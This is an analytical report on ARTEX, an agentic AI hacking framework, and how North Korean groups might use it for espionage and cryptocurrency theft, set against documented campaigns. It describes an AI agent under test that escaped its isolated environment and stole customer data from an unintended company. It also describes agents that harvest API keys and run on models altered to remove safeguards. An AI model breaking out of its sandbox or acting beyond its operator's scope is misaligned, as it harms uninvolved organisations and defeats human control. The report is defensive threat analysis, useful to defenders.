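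ARTEX uses no new techniques. It comes with 13 basic tools that penetration testers already used, and attackers often add others. It mainly tests websites and the interfaces through which programs exchange data, but Microsoft has also seen attackers use it to collect credentials, move between machines and give themselves more rights in cloud accounts. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks these frameworks mostly exploit easy weaknesses, such as default passwords, leaked credentials and badly configured systems. Organisations that have fixed these weaknesses leave the agents much less to exploit.

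The final report is left over from the program's original purpose, penetration testing, in which clients want to know how to reproduce each problem. An intruder could use the same report to get back in. One North Korean team could presumably pass it to another, though nobody has reported this.

### What a person has to supply

CrowdStrike's investigation of Vapor Panda, the China-linked espionage group that began using ARTEX on 17 October, gives the best view of an ARTEX operator at work. CrowdStrike recovered transcripts in which the operator intervened with messages in Chinese, labelled "human instruction". According to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike*, the operator told the agents to install web shells, extract administrators' passwords and list the security software on the network. The operator had to know what an intruder needs at each point, even without having to write the commands.

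The operator also supplied stolen data. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) describes an attack on a Greek government body in which the operator gave the agent a file exported from the body's mail server in 2022. The file contained authentication keys that had probably not changed since. The agent used them to pose as an administrator and read mailboxes, and found remote-access settings for the internal network in someone's sent mail. It used these settings with another key, which the operator said came from a May 2024 email leak, to enter the network.

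ARTEX could have done little of this without the old files. Onyx Sleet probably has a large collection of its own, stolen from defence contractors. Few people have time to try every old password and key in an archive that size, but an agent could do it with little human effort, and a few of the passwords and keys may still work. This might be one of ARTEX's most useful jobs for an established espionage group, although no source reports that North Koreans have used it this way.

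A newcomer has no such archive and may not know what to do with the results. CrowdStrike thinks the attacker behind the South Korean bank thefts was probably a 26-year-old from China. This person asked an AI system where to sell South Korean data. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI told Fu that this was a complete beginner's question. ARTEX made up for the attacker's lack of hacking skill, but not for the lack of contacts or a plan. Onyx Sleet already has the skill, and its government tells it what to look for, so ARTEX would mostly help it attack more organisations with the same staff.

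ARTEX can act outside its operator's control. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) reports that a researcher was testing AI models with ARTEX when the agent escaped its isolated environment. It broke into an internal sales application at WorkOS, a software company the researcher had not meant to target, and took customer data, which the researcher later deleted. If a state group's agent strayed like this, it could alert an organisation the group had no plans to attack, or one the group was already quietly watching.

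### The model and its price

DeepSeek's Flash models dominated the attackers' installations covered by the FBI's alert of 13 November. The alert attributes this to the models' lack of resistance, balance of capabilities and relatively low cost, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*.

Soha's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX* notes that the FBI took this finding from security researchers. The researchers could examine only the installations they could find and get into, which were probably the more carelessly run ones. DeepSeek was also popular with other users. In the week of 19 to 25 October, its newly updated Flash model ranked first in the world on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. The model accounted for about 18% of all use that week, based on figures in Global Times' *DeepSeek’s V4.1-Flash-1017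 model tops global weekly usage rankings*. Attackers may have chosen DeepSeek largely for the same reasons as other customers.

Price matters because the agents read a lot of text. In a single Vapor Panda intrusion, the planning agents took in about 1.4 billion tokens, the word fragments that providers charge for. The analysis firm Artificial Analysis put the price of DeepSeek's V4-Flash at $0.14 per million input tokens in August, according to Al Bayan's *نموذج ديب سيك الجديد للذكاء الاصطناعي هو الأقل كُلفة*. At that rate, those tokens would have cost about $196.

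This figure is rough because the group also used a second commercial model, and the models' output and the workers' reading would have added to the cost. But it agrees with researchers' estimate, relayed by Fu, that an operation lasting several days can cost as little as a few hundred dollars.

A leading American model would have cost far more. Artificial Analysis found that an average test cost three cents with V4-Flash and $3.15 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, or 105 times as much. If the same ratio held for an intrusion, one that cost $196 with V4-Flash would cost about $20,000 with Fable 5. A state group could pay that for an important target, but not for each of hundreds of minor ones.

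Google considers the cost of premium models and powerful computers one of the main barriers for attackers, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). Some attackers avoid this cost by stealing access. Amazon found an ARTEX campaign that used stolen access keys to pay for the models it used to find more keys. Help Net Security also reports that intruders in other cases ran up more than $100,000 in AI charges on a victim's account in one day, and that underground shops resell this kind of access.

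For North Korea, access to models is as much of a problem as price. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services there, so its hackers need false identities or accounts in other countries. In 2024, OpenAI closed the accounts it traced to Emerald Sleet. An attack program that depended on one American model could stop working as soon as the provider noticed. ARTEX accepts almost any model, including versions altered to remove their safeguards, and can switch providers automatically when it uses up its allowance with one. Closing one account would therefore inconvenience a North Korean operator but probably wouldn't end the operation.

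The alternatives also have drawbacks. If Onyx Sleet used DeepSeek's online service, a Chinese company could see which networks it was attacking and some of what it found there. Running a model on the group's own computers would avoid this, and Emerald Sleet already had software for doing so. But that takes powerful hardware, and downloadable models are somewhat weaker. Microsoft's annual security report, covered in Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026), puts them seven months behind closed models at running attacks. That gap matters little for trying known flaws on servers that nobody has updated in years.

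### Speed and success

CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers said that hackers working by hand typically entered up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. A rate of 1,500 an hour is one command every 2.4 seconds.

These figures measure activity rather than progress. @IT's *「人間とは明らかに違う」、15分でシステム深部に入り込むARTEX ログで分かる攻撃の特徴と痕跡* describes an attack on a company's Linux system that produced 240 log entries. A skilled intruder might have needed far fewer commands. Some errors suggested that several agents were working on the same task and overwriting each other's work. Other attempts failed because the agents lacked the necessary permissions or because security software stopped them from reaching more machines.

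Storm-0940's password guessing in October is the clearest example of speed not leading to access. The group's 151,000 failed attempts averaged about 460 per account, and no successful attempts were observed. At its peak rate of 2,900 a minute, the group could have made them all in 52 minutes. Faster guessing doesn't help when the right password isn't among the guesses, or when an account also requires a code or a security key.

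The group's successful cloud intrusions, some of which took under three hours, relied on the stolen ConnectWise credentials rather than guessing, but Microsoft's post made the two operations easy to confuse. The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* quotes a passage in which the group tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customers' cloud environments "at 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute", but the post's detailed figures give that rate for the failed guessing.

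Accounts of the FBI alert differ on the 2,250 as well. The Vanguard USA writes that the compromise gave access to all of them, while Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At “Machine Speed”* (2026) mentions only attempted sign-ins. Legal 500's version is more likely to be right, because Microsoft said most of the targeting failed.

In a campaign that overlaps with Storm-0940's activity, Google found that the attackers usually took about four hours to get from the first compromised account to deep access, and 15 minutes in the fastest case. Google counts from the first compromised account, while Microsoft counts from the first targeting, so the times are not directly comparable. But Google's typical time suggests that "under three hours" describes the group's quicker intrusions.

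Vapor Panda's success rate is less certain. The group used a single ARTEX controller to attack more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries in 11 days. CrowdStrike's report confirms activity after a break-in at nine of them, or less than 5%. The company told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 were compromised, or roughly 70%, but this includes cases in which it had only moderate confidence that the intrusion had succeeded. The true number is probably between nine and 140, and even nine in 11 days would be a lot for one operator working by hand.

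Speed also leaves defenders less time to respond. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, points out in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that an alert can arrive in seconds, but deciding to take an important system offline can take an hour. The five-minute theft Microsoft described would have ended well before such a decision.

### Which of Onyx Sleet's steps ARTEX could take over

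The last column of this table is inferred from the methods that government agencies and Microsoft had recorded for Onyx Sleet by 2024, the group's lures from 2026, and what other groups have done with ARTEX and similar frameworks.

| Step in Onyx Sleet's operations | Reported use of ARTEX or similar frameworks | Likely fit |
|---|---|---|
| Finding servers with known flaws | Scanning networks and mapping web applications | Good |
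| Exploiting those flaws | Attacking web applications | Good for simple flaws |
| Installing a web shell | Uploading web shells | Good |
| Stealing credentials | Collecting passwords and keys, then trying them elsewhere | Good |
| Moving to other machines | Moving through networks, with some attempts blocked | Fair |
| Sending lures to people | None found | Poor |
| Developing custom malware | Writing small programs for a single use | Poor |
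| Keeping quiet access for months | Adding credentials to keep access, but with little concealment | Poor |
| Choosing targets | Left to the operator | Poor |

ARTEX is well suited mostly to steps near the start of an intrusion, where Onyx Sleet's work is most repetitive. The group had already used an AI system to analyse published flaws, but it then had to find servers that still had them and test each one. ARTEX links these tasks, so a person would no longer have to transfer the results from one to the next.

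Onyx Sleet could then look closely at organisations it used to ignore. Roth argues that minor targets once faced only crude automated scans, because skilled attackers were too scarce to spend time on them. Agents can cheaply search an obscure company's forgotten web pages and old code. Such a company might make one component for a submarine, or have a login to a larger contractor's network. The FBI found that attackers had already used ARTEX to map relationships between organisations and enter through the weaker partner. This method would suit Onyx Sleet, which has attacked the same South Korean maker of business software at least three times, apparently to reach its customers.

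ARTEX would help Onyx Sleet less with its most difficult break-ins. The group has written its own exploits for South Korean security products, whereas Google describes ARTEX and similar frameworks as good at finding and exploiting "low-complexity vulnerabilities". Members who can write exploits for security products don't need an agent to try default passwords, but using one for that would give them more time for difficult work.

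Onyx Sleet could use ARTEX alongside its custom malware. Vapor Panda used ARTEX to attack organisations and then installed its own backdoor, BloodAlchemy, at nine of them. Onyx Sleet could likewise use ARTEX's agents to break in and then install TigerRAT, which it knows and can hide better.

Sorting stolen documents is a less certain case. Onyx Sleet's malware already searches for defence-related words in English and Korean, and a language model could also recognise a torpedo drawing that doesn't contain the word "torpedo". Vapor Panda's agent did something similar when it found the useful settings in a user's sent mail. But the model has to read the documents, so using an online model would mean sending another country's military secrets to the model's provider. An intelligence service would probably prefer to sort them on its own machines.

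Much less is known about Pearl Sleet's methods, so a step-by-step comparison isn't possible. Its reported targets (defectors, journalists and religious organisations) often have websites and online mail accounts but no one watching the logs at night. The Greek case shows that an ARTEX agent can read mailboxes once it has the right keys. If Pearl Sleet mainly wants people's messages and contacts, a tool that collects credentials well would be useful, and its noise would matter less than in an attack on a defence company.

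### Noise against secrecy

Google recorded an agent taking 27 actions in 23 seconds, faster than any person could, as it checked its permissions in a victim's cloud account. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that ARTEX also leaves its own name in files and accounts. In another intrusion that Google examined, the attackers used a company's notification system to send a test email to more than 1,300 of its staff, which an espionage group would be unlikely to want because it could reveal the intrusion.

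The agents are also easy to trap. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre expects them to interact with decoys because they try almost everything they find. A human intruder might be suspicious of a decoy such as a file of passwords left in the open.

But noisy attackers don't always get caught in time, because someone has to be watching the logs to notice even obvious signs. WorkOS admitted that it was slow to detect the stray agent. *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* describes a case, which it connects with the security company Barracuda, in which an attack spread from one unused cloud key to about ten cloud accounts over 44 hours before anyone detected it.

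Noise is also riskier for an intruder inside a network than outside it. Servers on the public internet receive automated scans all day, so another one attracts little attention. A burst of unusual commands inside a network stands out more, and the intruder has more to lose by then. Onyx Sleet could therefore reasonably use ARTEX to look for a way in and then continue by hand.

Hackers who attacked schools and universities in Africa and Latin America used CyberStrikeAI, another such framework, in a similar way. The Russian security company Kaspersky found that they broke in by hand, explored for about a day and then did nothing for two weeks before installing the agent. The agent took two minutes to secure its access and look around the first machine, and about five hours to map the network. A few days later, it spread to other machines, collected credentials and exported a database in less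 than an hour. This approach would suit a group that wants one particular set of files and doesn't mind being discovered afterwards, but it would be a poor choice for a group that wants to read a ministry's mail for years.

ARTEX may also help an espionage group like Onyx Sleet hide its identity. Thousands of people have copies of the program, so a victim that detects it may not be able to tell who is attacking. Onyx Sleet's custom malware is harder to detect, but it points to the group when investigators find it. If ARTEX fails at the edge of a network before the group installs anything of its own, the victim may never learn that North Korea was involved. Onyx Sleet has used open-source malware to conceal its identity before, so this could be part of the reason it uses ARTEX.

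Britain's NCSC warned on 24 November that developers may build later frameworks with stealth in mind. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that Google also expects more stealth, and that it predicted in a 16 November report that sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks would arrive within three to six months. A quieter program would suit Onyx Sleet's work inside networks much better, and because ARTEX is open source, the group could modify it without waiting for a new release. No one has reported a version altered by North Koreans.

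Microsoft judges that people still direct North Korean operations. According to OKDIARIO, that judgment covers the use of AI by all eight groups in the October survey, so it doesn't show how closely anyone at Onyx Sleet supervises ARTEX. Agents can also have considerable freedom under human direction. Vapor Panda's operator stepped in at decision points, and between those points the agents could run more than 1,500 commands an hour without waiting for approval.

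## How North Korean intrusions raise money, and where ARTEX would help

North Korean hackers make money from access to computers in four main ways. They steal cryptocurrency from companies, empty individuals' wallets, demand ransoms, and collect wages from employers they have deceived. ARTEX makes breaking in faster and cheaper, so it would help them make much more money only where breaking in is the main obstacle. Microsoft has not linked the program to any North Korean theft, so any estimate of its effect is an inference from how the hackers have made money before.

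### A few thefts bring in most of the money

The $2.02 billion that Chainalysis counted for 2025 was 51% more than North Korea stole the year before. About three quarters of it came from a single theft in February, when the hackers took roughly $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. PC Gamer's *North Korea's crypto thieving went into overdrive in 2025* quotes Chainalysis as saying the hackers set this record with 74% fewer known attacks. The hackers seem to have attacked less often, although Chainalysis warned that it may see only the most visible part of their activity.

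The figures for 2026 come from TRM Labs, another analysis firm. CoinGeek's *North Korean hackers stole two-thirds of crypto in 2026* reports the firm's count for the first half of the year, and TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* extends the count to 30 October.

| Period | Counted by | Stolen by North Korea | Share of all cryptocurrency thefts | Largest North Korean thefts |
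|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Chainalysis | $2.02 billion | Just under 60% | Bybit, about $1.5 billion |
| January to April 2026 | TRM Labs | About $577 million | 76% | KelpDAO, $292 million; Drift, $285 million |
| January to June 2026 | TRM Labs | About $643 million | 66% | KelpDAO and Drift |
| January to 30 October 2026 | TRM Labs | $7.4 billion | 85% | Binance, about $6.36 billion |

The 76% share for North Korea that Infobae cites from May came from two thefts, at Drift and KelpDAO, platforms that let people trade or lend cryptocurrency without a bank. North Korea's share then fell as other thieves stole more, until the October theft from the exchange Binance raised it to 85%. Without Binance, the share would be roughly 45%, based on TRM's figures.

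Over the longer term, a few large thefts also account for most of the money. TRM counts 100 North Korean thefts since 2017, worth $12.8 billion in total, and five of them make up $9.1 billion of that. The other 95 averaged about $39 million each.

TRM's totals cover only hacks and exploits, so they leave out the fake workers' wages and the proceeds of fraud. The totals also measure what the hackers stole, which can be far more than they keep.

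### How the hackers robbed Bybit and Binance

The Bybit theft began at Safe, the company whose software Bybit's staff used to approve transfers. The hackers took over a Safe developer's computer and changed the page that Bybit's staff saw. They then waited for a routine transfer from a cold wallet, whose keys are kept offline. The page showed an ordinary transfer, but by approving it the staff gave the hackers control of the wallet. Aviatrix, a network security company, cites CrowdStrike's description of the theft as a supply chain compromise worth $1.46 billion.

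Scanning Bybit's own servers with ARTEX would not have produced that approval, because it depended on Bybit's staff trusting third-party software.

The Binance theft is larger, and the company has described it in more detail. The hackers took about $6.34 billion on 29 October 2026, the day Microsoft published its survey of North Korean AI use. Two days later the FBI attributed the theft to TraderTraitor, the group it had blamed for the Bybit hack, according to Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026). IntelFusions equates TraderTraitor with Jade Sleet, which is not one of the two groups Microsoft saw using ARTEX.

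Yeni Şafak's *FBI* reports that North Korea denies the theft and that President Trump said "We don't know if it's North Korea". But the analysis firms Chainalysis, TRM and Elliptic also blamed North Korean hackers.

The attack took more than four months. In June, an engineer on Binance's wallet team, whom the company calls Engineer A, clicked on an advertisement while looking for an AI coding tool and installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program that installs other software on Macs. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the login details. Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026) reports that by then the hackers had learned what Engineer A's job was and who else worked on the wallets.

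In September, someone posing as a project director contacted Engineer B, whose profile on a job site mentioned Binance. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* describes how a supposed HR employee built trust by sharing a social media account that contained personal photos and videos. After a second interview, with the "CEO" of an invented company, Engineer B downloaded a programming assignment onto a work computer. The assignment contained malware that Binance's security software did not detect.

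On 20 October the hackers used Engineer B's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the computers of Engineer A and a third employee, Engineer C. Binance hasn't disclosed how the hackers misused the AI tool, according to Mynavi News' *Binance、約1兆円規模の暗号資産被害の手口を公表* (2026). On Engineer A's computer they found a token that let them install software in Binance's systems. Nine days later they used Engineer A's credentials to reach the service that signs withdrawals, and they moved most of the stolen money out in about 20 minutes.

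The Block's *Inside the largest crypto hack on record* (2026) reports that the hackers had spent at least 36 hours preparing on the blockchains, including testing their code on three wallets. The code that emptied the Ethereum wallet had about 130 lines. Simone Imbrescia of the security company Immunefi said the hard part can be getting into a system powerful enough to make such simple code devastating.

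ARTEX could plausibly have done some of the work on 20 October, since its agents are good at searching computers for passwords and tokens. But saving a few hours would have made little difference to an attack that lasted months, and a burst of unusual commands might have alerted Binance. Accounts of the company's report don't mention ARTEX. UNN's *Through a fake job interview*, citing Fortune, says the report describes mainly traditional phishing, although many people first assumed the hackers had used AI to break in.

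The hackers' main difficulty was reaching the right people. Only a limited number of engineers have direct access to the wallets, a person familiar with the theft told reporters, according to The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack*. The hackers also had to try repeatedly. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) reports that Binance had stopped 57 suspected North Korean attacks in 2026, many of which used fake interviews or malicious developer tools.

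The theft from Drift followed a similar pattern. ABC Money's *North Korea Has Stolen More Crypto in 18 Months Than Most Nations* (2026) describes how the attackers spent weeks preparing, manipulated the people who approved transactions, and then carried out the theft in about 12 minutes. AI can help with this kind of deception, and CrowdStrike (2026) tied North Korea's 2025 thefts to it. But that help comes from tools that write messages and create false identities, which ARTEX does not do.

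### Turning stolen cryptocurrency into usable money

Hackers who steal from an exchange can still lose the money if it is frozen. Part of the Binance haul was in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies that usually follow the price of the dollar and that their issuers can freeze, so the hackers rushed to exchange them for currencies that nobody can freeze. Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) describes how they changed $325 million in stablecoins into Ethereum worth $285 million, a loss of about 12%, in nearly 20 minutes. On some trades they accepted losses of as much as 26%.

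The issuers began freezing the stablecoins less than an hour after the first money left. Binance says about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total, was frozen or intercepted. TRM estimated on 30 October that the hackers still held $2.4 billion in assets that no issuer could freeze.

Even that money is hard to spend. The FBI has published 628 addresses linked to the theft and asked companies to block transactions from them. *When Crypto Theft Becomes State Policy* reports that Chainalysis found North Korea took about 45 days to launder the money from earlier thefts, much of it through Chinese-language services. Ari Redbord of TRM expects laundering the Binance money to take months, according to ETV Bharat's *FBI Blames North Korea For $6.3 Billion Binance Crypto Hack* (2026).

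The hackers need traders and exchanges that will accept stolen money, and enough time to move it in small amounts. Faster intrusion doesn't provide either. It could even make laundering harder, because after several large thefts in quick succession the hackers would need the same launderers for all of them at once.

### Smaller thefts, ransoms and wages

Thefts from individual developers bring in much less. HexagonalRodent found wallets worth up to $12 million in the first quarter of 2026. Even if it had emptied them all, it would have earned about $4,400 per infected computer, and at that rate it would have needed more than 130 years to match the Binance theft.

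*When Crypto Theft Becomes State Policy* gives a Chainalysis figure of 158,000 for personal wallet thefts in general. PC Gamer attributes about 160,000 such thefts in 2025 to North Korea, which seems to be a misreading and makes this route look larger.

The slow steps are persuading developers to run an infected test and getting past the hardware devices that protect some wallets. ARTEX helps with neither, and it usually can't reach a developer's laptop directly from the internet. Infobae reports that Microsoft has seen ARTEX campaigns search public code for exposed keys, so ARTEX could look for wallet keys that developers have published by mistake, though a much simpler program can do that too.

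Some North Korean groups seem to specialise in small thefts and others in large ones. CrowdStrike's *LABYRINTH CHOLLIMA Evolves into Three Adversaries* distinguishes two groups that target cryptocurrency, GOLDEN CHOLLIMA and PRESSURE CHOLLIMA, partly by the scale of their operations. GOLDEN CHOLLIMA typically makes smaller thefts at a steadier pace, according to CFOtech Asia, while CrowdStrike attributes the Bybit theft to PRESSURE CHOLLIMA.

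ARTEX would be more useful for ransom attacks. An attacker can demand a ransom from almost any organisation that needs its files, so it matters less which network the agents get into. iTnews reports that Google has seen several groups, including extortion crews, use ARTEX in intrusions since late August. Onyx Sleet already has experience turning access into ransom payments from its Maui attacks on hospitals.

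The later steps would stay slow, because the victim has to decide whether to pay and someone has to negotiate and launder the money. The sums are also modest by North Korean standards. The average demand in the recent Medusa attacks was $260,000, and more than 24,000 victims would have to pay that much to match what the hackers took from Binance. But one such payment would cover the AI costs of hundreds of intrusions at a few hundred dollars each, which could matter a good deal to a unit that pays for its own servers.

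Onyx Sleet could avoid the negotiations by selling its access to another gang. But ARTEX might lower the price of that access, because gangs can download the same program and break into poorly protected networks themselves.

Earning wages from remote jobs depends least on breaking in, because the employer gives the worker access. The hard parts are getting hired and finding accomplices. Running ARTEX on the employer's laptop would put the salary at risk without increasing it. But a worker at a cryptocurrency company can be worth far more to North Korea than the salary. According to *When Crypto Theft Becomes State Policy*, Chainalysis found that North Koreans had got jobs at exchanges and their suppliers, which gives them inside access that outside hackers would need months of deception to get.

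### How others have used ARTEX for money

Other attackers have used ARTEX to make money in several campaigns, none of which investigators have attributed to North Korea. The attacks on South Korean financial companies are the best documented. The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools* reports that at least nine banks either said they had been targeted or were named as targets in local media. The attacker took data on roughly 67,000 people, of whom about 40,000 were linked to Yegaram Savings Bank and 25,000 to Shinhan Bank.

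The attacker used ARTEX to find weaknesses and get into particular services. One let brokers check on loan applications, and another supported bank employees working on mobile devices, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). The reports describe stolen personal data, not transfers out of customers' accounts.

Finding a buyer for that data was the slow step. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* reports that the attacker asked Claude to help find Korean groups that trade such data on Telegram, but it does not mention a completed sale.

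CrowdStrike attributed the attacks to a Chinese speaker because the attacker wrote prompts in Chinese and used ARTEX. The prompts are the better evidence. CrowdStrike inferred the attacker's probable age and location from a request for a CV, which also named a university in Guangdong. That request alone is not a reason to suspect North Korea's fake workers, although they also ask AI for CVs.

Microsoft has published too little about Storm-3358's attacks on financial organisations to tell whether the group steals money directly, sells data or demands ransoms.

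AWS, Amazon's cloud company, found ARTEX being used for a different kind of business. It said that the requests ARTEX agents sent to its decoy systems contained the agents' operating memory. In the main campaign, which ran its AI models on stolen keys, agents took the keys from AI applications open to the internet, checked that they worked, and added them to a shared pool.

Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* adds that the operators told the agents to go through countries in a fixed order, prefer companies' live websites to personal projects, and grade each key by what it gave access to. The operators had therefore designed a business that the agents could largely run. North Korean hackers could also use such keys, but they would have to sell them to raise money for the state.

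In the campaign against cryptocurrency exchanges, the attackers tried to defeat identity checks with real-time video deepfakes. An exchange may ask new customers to show their faces on camera, so a convincing deepfake could let a thief open an account in someone else's name and use it to launder money. Of the published ARTEX campaigns, this one comes closest to easing laundering, North Korea's slowest step. But the help would come from the deepfakes, not from ARTEX's ability to break into networks, and laundering billions would take a great many accounts.

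Amazon warned that attackers had not necessarily breached every target in the records. The Vanguard USA reports that Amazon attributed the activity with moderate confidence to several separate groups linked to China. Its reasons included prompts in simplified Chinese and computers set to China's time zone. Some instructions to the agents also excluded targets in mainland China.

### More break-ins or larger thefts

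These cases suggest that ARTEX could give North Korea more cheap access to networks, which it could use for ransom or resell. Extortion crews already use ARTEX, and Vapor Panda's single operator got into at least nine organisations in 11 days. For Onyx Sleet, even a few extra ransoms a year could pay for a lot of espionage.

The theft totals suggest that North Korea's overall income would change much less. TRM found that attacks on infrastructure and operations made up about 15% of all cryptocurrency thefts in the first half of 2026 but caused roughly 76% of the losses. North Korea stole a record amount in 2025 through fewer known attacks. Its most profitable hackers already seem to have enough ways into ordinary networks. They need access to the few people and systems that can move billions, and they have mostly gained it through patience and deception.

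The best counterargument is that a large theft can start at a small company. Hackers stole from Bybit through a supplier, and Storm-0940 has already used ARTEX against a supplier's customers. AI agents could cheaply search hundreds of little-known software companies for one that an exchange depends on. If an intrusion costs $200 in AI fees and could lead to a $1 billion theft, it breaks even on average with a one in five million chance of success.

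That calculation leaves out the cost of the people needed to recognise a useful supplier and then spend months exploiting it, and the risk that the supplier would notice a failed attempt and improve its security. But the potential gain is large enough that North Korea could reasonably try, especially if it used ARTEX only to find the first way in.

Whether it does so depends partly on which groups have ARTEX. Microsoft has reported its use by Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet, neither of which is known for thefts on this scale. CrowdStrike found that the North Korean groups it classifies as separate still share tools and infrastructure, which it took as a sign of central coordination. If Onyx Sleet finds that ARTEX works well, the groups that rob exchanges could probably get Onyx Sleet's modified copy and advice fairly easily.
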